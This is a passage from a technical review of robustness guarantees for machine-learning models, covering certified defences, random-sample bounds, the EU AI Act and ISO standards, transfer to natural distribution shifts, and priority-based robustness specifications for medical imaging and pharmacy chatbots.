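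A shared set also lets researchers compare models, as RobustBench does with its fixed bounds. A certificate remains valid whatever attack someone invents later, whereas the MeanSparse defences lost accuracy once someone designed an attack for them. Both advantages are good reasons for researchers to use a norm ball, but neither requires the ball to be realistic, so a hospital can't conclude from them that it resembles the hospital's own scans.

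### What a random sample can guarantee

The strongest objection to the argument is that a guarantee needs no perturbation set. Suppose a hospital draws 3,000 scans at random from those its model reads, asks radiologists to label them, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.1%. The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that the model is wrong on at most one scan in a thousand. This guarantee applies to real scans and requires no distance, bound or causal graph. Randomized smoothing uses the same kind of calculation when it counts votes.

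The guarantee covers only the average error rate over scans like those in the sample. Suppose a faulty coil leaves a mark on one scan in 10,000, and the model is wrong on all the marked scans and no others. A random sample of 3,000 scans has a 74% chance (0.9999^3000) of including no marked ones, so the hospital would probably see no errors and announce its limit of 0.1%. That limit would be correct, since the true error rate is 0.01%. But if the hospital reads 200,000 scans a year, the model will fail on about 20 of them, and the hospital probably won't have seen this kind of failure in the sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one marked scan, it would need to label about 30,000 scans.

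The limit also stops applying when the scans change. If the fault spreads until it marks one scan in ten, the error rate rises to 10%. Anyone able to add the mark deliberately could make the model fail every time.

This reply to the objection has limits, because sampling works well for rare problems that someone has thought of. If the hospital already knows about the mark, it can collect 300 marked scans and test the model on those. If the model makes no errors on them, its error rate on marked scans is at most 1%, with 95% confidence.

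A certificate helps only if the perturbation set includes the mark. Suppose the mark changes a scan by an ℓ2 distance of 0.8, and the model is certified at a radius of 1 on 90% of scans. If the fault affects scans at random, the model must be right on at least 90% of the marked ones, even if no one has seen the mark before. If the mark changes a scan by 12.8, as the brighter scanner did, the certificate gives no protection.

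The 90% is an estimate from a sample of scans. The sample supports generalizing from test scans to future scans, and the certificate supports generalizing from each scan to its altered versions. The objection refutes the claim that every guarantee needs a threat model, but not the narrower claim that every worst-case guarantee needs one.

### Simplified threats in research

The verification competition gives a rough measure of how much certification research uses simplified threats. For most benchmarks, Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' own descriptions. The counts below group the benchmarks by those descriptions. Local robustness means that the answer must stay correct for every input in a set around one given input.

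| Property to prove | Benchmarks, 2025 | Benchmarks, 2026 | Instances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 10 | 11 | 2,227 |
| Local robustness and other properties | 2 | 2 | 182 |
| Other properties only | 10 | 10 | 814 |
| No description published | 3 | 7 | 395 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 3,618 |

In 2025, 12 of the 22 described benchmarks included local robustness. Two of the other ten, the power-grid benchmark and one on generated images, are borderline because they also vary the inputs around a chosen point.

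The other properties are quite varied. In the ACAS Xu problems, a verifier checks whether a network gives suitable advice to aircraft across whole regions of possible encounters. In a benchmark on database software, it checks whether a larger input always produces a larger output. Only seven of the ten come from an application, because the other three use artificial networks built to test or compare verifiers.

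Local robustness has a larger share when counted by instances, at 62% of the 2026 total, but almost half of those instances belong to safeNLP, the benchmark of small sentence classifiers. Without safeNLP, the share falls to 45%.

Of the ten local robustness benchmarks in 2025, seven concern small changes to pixels, while MetaRoom, the slanted digits and safeNLP start from a more realistic mechanism. safeNLP rewrites each sentence without changing its meaning, either by altering characters and words or by having a language model rephrase it. It then converts each version into a list of 30 numbers and draws the smallest box that contains them all. The box may not cover every other way to phrase the sentence.

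Anyone may propose a benchmark for the competition, and the participants vote on which ones count in the regular track, so the competition isn't a random sample of research. According to the paper on slanted digits, researchers study norm-bounded changes to image networks more often than real-world shifts, which agrees with the count of pixel benchmarks. Simplified threats dominate the certification of image classifiers, but they account for only about half of the competition's problems.

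### Robustness evidence for medical models

Developers of medical AI seldom offer evidence of this kind. Xian and colleagues surveyed more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many medical tasks.

| Robustness evidence | Share of models |
|---|---|
| none | 31.4% |
| consistent results on several datasets | 33.3% |
| data from external sites | 9.8% |
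| shifted data | 5.9% |
| synthetic data | 3.9% |

A model can appear in more than one row because some developers ran several tests. The percentages are consistent with a total of 51 models, of which 16 had no robustness assessment and 17 relied on several datasets. None of these kinds of evidence requires developers to state a perturbation set.

These figures and Xian and colleagues' own statement that robustness evaluations generally use simplified threats can both be right, because the statement is about technical evaluations in machine learning, while the survey is about what the developers of medical models report. The survey covers one field and a little over 50 models, so it doesn't show what developers do in banking or car manufacturing.

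Safety engineers may also set the adversarial threat aside. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for software that detects tracks. The engineers considered how likely it was that someone would craft adversarial inputs. The paper's method lets them argue that robustness to attacks is irrelevant to the application, provided that a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application approves the argument. The software must instead withstand the difficult conditions listed in its operational design domain, the description of where and when it is supposed to work. This priority-based test needs no norm ball. The example shows that a careful safety process can do without the usual threat model, though a single example doesn't establish how common the practice is.

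### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which turns the Act into technical tests, quotes the main ones. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Systems must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" and must resist outsiders who try to alter their use or outputs. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists a separate duty to take measures against adversarial attacks and against poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data.

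Article 15 names kinds of threat but doesn't define a perturbation set, a bound or a method of measurement. The technical redundancy it mentions, such as backup systems, can make a system robust but doesn't test whether it is. A certificate at 8/255, an attack that fails at 8/255 and steady accuracy at a second hospital are very different kinds of evidence, and the article doesn't specify which is enough. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act itself acknowledges that benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking.

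Legal scholars also interpret the article in terms of behaviour. In its discussion of misuse, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes robustness to mean that a system keeps working as intended when people deliberately try to bypass its safeguards. This would include withstanding instructions meant to trick a chatbot, even if they are far from the original prompt by any edit distance.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. This at least names a type of test, but again it doesn't specify a set of changes to test against or a pass mark.

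The missing detail is supposed to come from harmonized standards. Providers don't have to follow them, but a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the Act. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the task in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. In November 2025, Tamponi and colleagues reported that the standards were late and expected to be finished in early 2026. They found that the planned work on robustness consisted mostly of general rules for all systems.

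The international ISO/IEC 24029 series is the most relevant to certification. Its first part, the technical report with the "any circumstances" definition, is the only international document on robustness that the European bodies had adopted by then. It sorts the methods for neural networks into three groups:

- Statistical methods measure how far performance drops from an undisturbed reference.
- Formal methods give mathematical proofs but depend on restrictive assumptions.
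- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 deals with formal methods, the type of method that produces certificates. Tamponi and colleagues describe the whole series as high-level and doubt that it gives providers enough detail to choose perturbations and thresholds. When they wrote, the European bodies had not adopted Part 2, and a third part, on adversarial robustness and distribution shift, was still in preparation.

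Aviation comes closer to requiring proofs. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on using formal methods to check trained models. Collins also proposed a competition benchmark with networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component. The benchmark's robustness problems vary 2 to 16 sensor readings by 5% to 40%. Other problems require the predicted lifetime to move in the right direction as a reading rises, or to stay within a given range. These sets and bounds are specific enough for an engineer to judge whether, for example, a 5% sensor error is realistic. But Collins chose them for a competition, and neither the benchmark nor the joint report requires manufacturers to meet them.

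Medical rules give developers less guidance. Medical devices that count as high-risk under the AI Act must meet Article 15, which has the gaps described above. Xian and colleagues found that the US HTI-1 rule, which covers health-record software and its clinical decision support tools, concentrates on transparency and lacks detailed robustness requirements. It therefore gives developers no perturbation set, bound or test method. They attribute the gap partly to the lack of agreed minimum safety levels for particular medical uses.

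### A proposed remedy for vague rules

Tamponi and colleagues argue that no general rule can define robustness, partly because the aspect of performance that must stay stable differs between systems. A filter that selects videos for children should keep its precision, the share of selected videos that are harmless. A system that looks for shoplifters may need to keep its recall, the share of shoplifters it catches. Certified accuracy treats all errors alike, so a tumour detector could have high certified accuracy even if it has few certificates for scans that show tumours.

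The other question is which changes the system must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One team tested a kidney-cancer network with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis network on chest X-rays from Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured performance the same way before and after the change, but a model that passed one test could easily fail the other.

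The proposed remedy is a layered set of standards. General standards would set out shared principles and terms. Standards for each field, such as health care, would list the relevant perturbations, their causes and ways to reduce the harm. The standards bodies would also keep a public collection of recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions.

The formal request for the standards already allows specifications by field, but a report from the European Commission's research centre favours a few general requirements that are clear enough to apply. Tamponi and colleagues think it hardly feasible for requirements to be both that general and that clear, and the wide variety of perturbations and tests in use supports their view.

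Lists of perturbations for each field would supply some of the knowledge that certification lacks. Someone would still have to turn an entry such as "a different scanner model" into a perturbation set, using a formula or a collection of scans, and decide how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Providers' contributions would also be non-binding, so a company could still look for the easiest test that seemed to fit.

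In a similar proposal for medicine, Xian and colleagues want the research community to endorse a list of scenarios for each task. Each scenario would lead to a few quantitative tests with guarantees. For a change in contrast, the guarantee could be a certificate over a stated range. For differences between manufacturers' scanners, it would have to be a confidence bound from a random sample of each manufacturer's scans, at least until someone can describe those differences mathematically.

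## What a certificate leaves uncovered

A model can be wrong about an input and still have a valid certificate for it. The certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, and if the model is already wrong, that different answer may be the right one. Cullen and colleagues point out that researchers usually present the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description assumes that nobody has altered the input and that the model's answer is right.

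Suppose a model reduces each scan to a single number z and answers "tumour" when z is above 0. Someone tampers with a scan that shows a tumour, moving its z from 0.3 to −0.7, so the model answers "no tumour". No change smaller than 0.7 can alter that answer, so the tampered scan gets a certified radius of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that tampered inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to a boundary, but no theory guarantees this. They conclude that a user can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate.

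Their own example is the classifier, mentioned earlier, that gives one class 75% of the votes everywhere. At a noise level of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 0.34. The classifier's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at any smaller radius is 10%, but computing that figure requires the correct labels, which aren't available when the model is in use. Users see the same class and radius for every image, even if the answer is wrong or someone has tampered with the image.

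Cullen and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that certificates can help an attacker. No failure exists within the certified radius, so an attacker who can see the radius has less space to search. They therefore advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### The case for certifying anyway

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend ℓp certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They regard robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. A model that fails on changes too small to see is unfit for such use, even though real attackers have other options. They add that nobody can formally define in general when two images look alike. A second neural network could judge the likeness, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once. Methods developed for norm balls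 also apply to some other threats, such as rotations, where the bound is on the angle.

Their other main argument is that certification ends the cycle in which each new defence is broken by a new attack, because certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy against every attacker who stays within ε. Mangal and colleagues prove this under the assumptions that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label does not change within ε of each input, which some MNIST bounds violate.

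A system can compute a certificate for each input as it arrives and refuse to answer if there is none. If an altered input x passes the check, the model gives the same answer everywhere within ε of x. The original input lies within that distance, so the model's answer on x is the one it would have given without the attack.

In the example with the single number z, let ε be 0.5. An attacker limited to 0.5 can bring the scan from 0.3 down to −0.2. The model is wrong there, but the boundary is only 0.2 away, so the system refuses to answer. A certified "no tumour" requires a z of −0.5 or less, which is a change of at least 0.8. The tampering described above succeeded because it moved z by 1. A drawback of the check is that the system also refuses to answer for the unaltered scan. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit refusals to make a system less useful.

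Such a system needs certificates almost instantly, which rules out most smoothing and branching methods. Mangal and colleagues prefer Lipschitz networks. They cite a proof that, when classes are well separated, some function is perfectly accurate, robust and easy to certify in this way. The proof doesn't show that training can find that function, and even LipNeXt misclassifies many unaltered ImageNet photographs.

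### What the dispute is about

The two papers hardly disagree about the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction can't change if an attacker is known to stay within the certified bound, and Mangal and colleagues accept that an ℓp ball doesn't contain rotations and other harmless-looking changes. Both also report that certified defences have had little use outside research.

The proof about refusals assumes that the attacker stays within ε. Cullen and colleagues object that real attackers need not respect this bound, and Gilmer and colleagues' search for attackers who do supports them. The minimum-requirement argument partly survives this objection. It holds when the real threats include every change within ε, since a model must then withstand all of those changes to withstand the threats. But if the only threat is a rotated scan, a model could fail on some contrived pixel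 pattern and still be safe in use.

They also differ over whether partial protection does more good than harm. Cullen and colleagues concede that any improvement in robustness helps in principle, but they expect users to treat a "guarantee" as complete and neglect other precautions. They call this security theatre and compare it with privacy guarantees that companies use as advertising. The worry is plausible, but they support it with this analogy rather than with observations of people using certified models. It is a good reason to state the bound next to every certificate, but it is a weaker argument against computing certificates at all.

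### Transfer to other attacks and to ordinary damage

An attacker can also measure changes differently from the certificate. Cullen and colleagues give the general conversion. A certificate of radius r in ℓp covers ℓq changes of the same size if q is smaller than p. If q is larger, it covers them only up to

r · d^(1/q − 1/p),

where d is the number of input values. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ this is the division by √d described earlier. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it reduces an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to a third of one brightness step, a change too small for an 8-bit file to store. Cullen and colleagues suggest combining certificates for several kinds of change, though each adds to the computation.

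A model may well withstand more than its certificate proves. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that training for ℓp robustness also helps with unfamiliar data, but experimental results on this are mixed.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, tested networks on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with ordinary damage such as stripes and altered brightness. It compared standard, adversarial and certified training, using ℓ∞ bounds of 0.1 and 0.3 for the latter two, and measured the fraction of normal accuracy each network kept. Certified training did better than standard training on every kind of damage except brightness, where adversarial training also failed. Certified training helped more than adversarial training when only the edges of the digit remained, but less with stripes. ℓ∞-robust networks also do poorly on fog. Fog and brightness changes both shift large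 areas of an image together, which these networks may handle badly.

The strength of the damage matters as well as its kind. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) varied the degree of a shift and found that training on strongly shifted data sometimes protected a model against all milder shifts, but in other cases helped little or even made the model worse on them. A test at one strength can therefore be misleading about lower strengths. A certificate over a range of brightness avoids this problem because it covers every value in the range.

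### Transfer to natural shifts

The largest comparison of synthetic and natural shifts is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The models included 78 with standard training and 86 designed to be robust. The natural shifts used unmodified images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

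More accurate models usually do better on new data too, so Taori and colleagues separate robustness from accuracy. They fit a curve β that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the original data. A model's effective robustness is then

ρ = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on original data).

Suppose standard models that score 80% on the original data usually score 70% on the shifted data. A model that scores 80% on the original data but 75% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points. But a training method could raise effective robustness just by lowering accuracy on the original data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the gain in accuracy on the shifted data over the same model without the special training.

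Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on the newly collected photographs of ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to ℓp attacks. Robustness to ℓp attacks was therefore almost no help in predicting a model's effective robustness on the new photographs.

The results on videos were more favourable. The test takes one frame and looks for the worst prediction among very similar neighbouring frames. Such frames are about as close as natural data come to a small perturbation set.

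| Video dataset | Average effective robustness, ℓp-robust models | Average relative robustness, ResNet-50 models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |

The ℓp-robust models lost less accuracy between frames than their starting accuracy predicted. But their starting accuracy was so much lower that the ordinary networks were still more accurate on the worst frames. One exception was a network trained with PGD, which had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on ImageNet-R, a dataset of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

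Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and in 2020 it didn't help much. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a family of models that learn from images and their captions. Without distance-bounded training or training on ImageNet's own labels, these models reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data by up to 75%, averaged over seven natural shifts.

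Training on varied data also leaves some shifts uncovered. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* found that even a very mild shift could disproportionately reduce CLIP models' accuracy if the models had rarely seen that kind of shift in training. Models trained from scratch lost less accuracy.

All these results concern classifiers of photographs and digits, and most of the robust models had been trained against attacks and had no certificates. A certified medical model might still do well on a new scanner, but the results show that one can't infer its performance there from a certificate for a small ball, so someone has to test it on scans from the new machine.

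### Specifications built from priorities

Xian and colleagues propose starting instead from a list of situations the model must handle, which they call a robustness specification. They borrow the idea from software engineering, where teams that can't run every test run the most important ones first. To build a specification, the tester needs to know which process degrades the inputs and which measure of performance must be maintained despite it.

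They wrote two examples. The first is for a chatbot that helps pharmacy customers buy over-the-counter medicines. The chatbot must handle conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, dosage limits, drug interactions, spelling mistakes and questions about drugs that don't exist. The second is the list already mentioned for an assistant that drafts MRI reports. That list also includes changes in contrast and resolution, comparisons of up to five images, the order in which signs of a disease appear, and images that aren't MRI scans.

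Sometimes a system should refuse a request or an input. The chatbot must turn down requests for prescription drugs, and the MRI assistant may decline a scan of very poor quality. An ordinary certificate requires the answer to stay the same, so it can't cover these cases unless success is defined differently.

The entry on contrast can become a test with a bound on one parameter. The figures here are invented:

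1. The hospital finds that contrast on its scanners varies between 0.8 and 1.25 times the usual level. The perturbation set contains every version of a scan with its brightness values multiplied by a factor in that range.
2. The tester reduces each drafted report to a verdict, such as whether it mentions a tumour.
3. The assistant processes 200 copies of the scan, each multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.2. Two factors in a row multiply, so their logarithms add, and the smoothing argument for brightness applies to the logarithm.
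4. The range reaches 0.223 in either direction on the logarithmic scale, so the right verdict needs a true vote share above Φ(0.223/0.2), or 87%. If at least 188 of the 200 copies give the right verdict, the tester can claim this with 99.9% confidence.

The certificate then covers every factor in the range, as long as no brightness value is cut off at the top of the scale. It applies to the majority verdict, not to any single drafted report, but the hospital could flag any draft that contradicts the majority.

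The chatbot's duty to refuse requests for prescription drugs can't become a test of this kind, because no edit distance separates the requests it should accept from those it should refuse. In the United States, a customer can buy 200 mg ibuprofen tablets off the shelf but needs a prescription for 800 mg ones, and the two requests differ by one character. Two requests for the same prescription drug may have no words in common, and one may come only after ten turns about something else.

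A random sample can test this entry instead. Pharmacists could draw 650 requests for prescription drugs from their records and act them out with the chatbot. If it wrongly agrees twice, its true error rate on such requests is below 1%, with 95% confidence. They should also act out permitted requests, since a chatbot that refused everyone would otherwise pass. As with the hospital's random sample of scans, the 1% limit doesn't cover requests from someone trying to cause a failure.

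### Weaknesses of priority-based tests

A developer who writes the list of priorities has an incentive to include what the model already does well. The community endorsement that Xian and colleagues propose could help prevent this. Both of their examples also describe a system as "extensively tested" without setting a passing error rate, so two developers could claim to meet the same list with very different models.

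A list also omits whatever its writers didn't think of. The MRI example covers the four leading scanner manufacturers, so a hospital with a fifth gets no assurance. Neither example mentions users who write in a second language. Xian and colleagues note that several degradation mechanisms can act on a task at once. Testing one entry at a time won't show how they combine, and the MRI assistant's ten entries make 45 pairs. A certificate, however, may cover some faults that nobody foresaw, as long as they stay inside its perturbation set.

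### How realistic medical robustness tests are

In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) checked how closely existing tests resemble clinical work. They searched for studies from January 2023 to September 2025, found 9,440 records and kept 33 that tested the robustness of a medical language model.

Two physicians independently judged each study, and a senior specialist was available to settle disagreements. A test counted as plausible if a practising clinician could pose the question in routine communication or documentation. The question could contain false information, because patients misremember and notes are incomplete, but it couldn't depend on intent to deceive the model.

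| Judgement | Studies |
|---|---|
| plausible | 11 |
| implausible: deceptive intent | 15 |
| implausible: doesn't fit any clinical process | 3 |
| implausible: swaps a basic attribute of the patient | 1 |
| mixed | 3 |

One of the three studies that fit no clinical process replaced important medical terms with an artificial placeholder, whereas a real note would say the information was unknown or not documented. Involving experts didn't ensure realism. Of the 19 studies that involved experts, 8 were plausible, compared with 3 of the 14 that didn't.

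The main result follows partly from the definitions. Ten of the 33 studies used only adversarial prompts, which the review defines by their intent to exploit a model, so those studies could hardly have counted as plausible. Some judgements are debatable. The physicians classified a study of whether small talk distracts ChatGPT as deceptive, though small talk is common in clinics. One of the 11 studies judged plausible was the review team's own. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the coding is subjective and call their scale preliminary. The review is fair evidence that deliberate deception dominates these tests, but the exact split could easily change with different judges.

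An implausible test may still be worth running. Several of the studies hid instructions in images or text, which no clinician would do but a real attacker might. Chang and colleagues want both kinds of test, and say the current evidence is too weak to guide the use of these models in clinical decision support.

The difference matters when people interpret failure rates. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. For each model, an automated opponent altered 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. It altered each question for up to five rounds, choosing each change based on the model's previous answers. On average, 94% of the correct answers became wrong. The most resistant model, o4-mini from 2025, failed on 69%.

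Pan and colleagues describe these alterations as plausible pressures, but the review classified the alterations in what appears to be an earlier version of their study as deceptive. Both descriptions are partly right, because patients do add irrelevant details but don't read each answer and choose the next change most likely to cause an error. The 94% comes from a guided search, so it is weak evidence of how often such models would fail in a clinic.

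### Changing the topic but not the answer

Testers can also use medical knowledge to decide which changes to an input should not change a model's answer. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) studied a model that labels medical articles by type, such as randomized trial or case report. A study's type doesn't depend on which disease or drug it concerns, so they used a large medical vocabulary to find the names of diseases, drugs, genes and similar things in 33,205 test articles and replaced them with other names of the same kind.

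In the harshest setting, they replaced every such name and also randomly deleted, inserted or swapped some words. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds.

| Model | F1, original text | F1, altered text | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.41% |
| Training for robustness | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.94% |

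The more robust model was trained on articles, half of which had their medical names replaced by general markers, such as a single marker for all drugs. A second training objective discouraged it from encoding an article's topic. It lost fewer labels on altered text than the original model did, and was no less accurate on the original text. The original model was particularly weak on randomized trials, where its F1 score fell by 0.192 on altered text. The more robust model's score fell by 0.114.

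These changes come with a stated reason why the label should stay the same, which an edit-distance ball doesn't provide. But they aren't always realistic. In one example, a sentence on diet and colorectal cancer became one about a stage IV tumour in the dome of the bladder, and the random deletions then damaged its grammar. Ming and colleagues also drew the replacements without searching for the most harmful ones, so a guided search could probably change more than a fifth of the correct labels.

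### Combining certificates with sampled tests

A tester can combine the two approaches by using the kind of evidence that each entry in a specification allows. For the MRI assistant, the tester might divide the work as follows.

| Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|
| contrast | certificate over a range of factors |
| cropping | a run on every allowed crop, if there are few enough |
| spelling mistakes in the prompt | certificate for a few character edits, on a yes-or-no verdict |
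| scanners from four manufacturers | random sample of scans from each |
| conversations of up to 15 turns | sampled conversations |
| requests unrelated to radiology | sampled requests, plus a search for ones that get through |

A tester can also combine both kinds of evidence in one experiment. Suppose the hospital draws 300 scans at random from each manufacturer's machines and runs the contrast test on all of them. The right verdict is certified over the whole range of contrast on these numbers of scans:

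| Manufacturer | Certified and correct | Lower limit for future scans, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 285 of 300 | 92% |
| B | 282 of 300 | 91% |
| C | 279 of 300 | 90% |
| D | 252 of 300 | 80% |

For manufacturer A, the hospital can say that the majority verdict will be right on at least 92% of future scans even if each has the worst contrast in the range. Certifying all 1,200 scans together would have given 91.5% and hidden the problem with manufacturer D. The experiment takes 240,000 runs of the assistant, which is a lot for one entry but feasible.

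If a manufacturer updates its software, the hospital needs a new sample. Failures that neither the certificates nor the samples cover will first appear in use. Xian and colleagues propose linking specifications to incident reports to help developers find and fix weaknesses. An entry added after such a report can get a certificate if someone can describe the fault as a set, and a sampled test if not.
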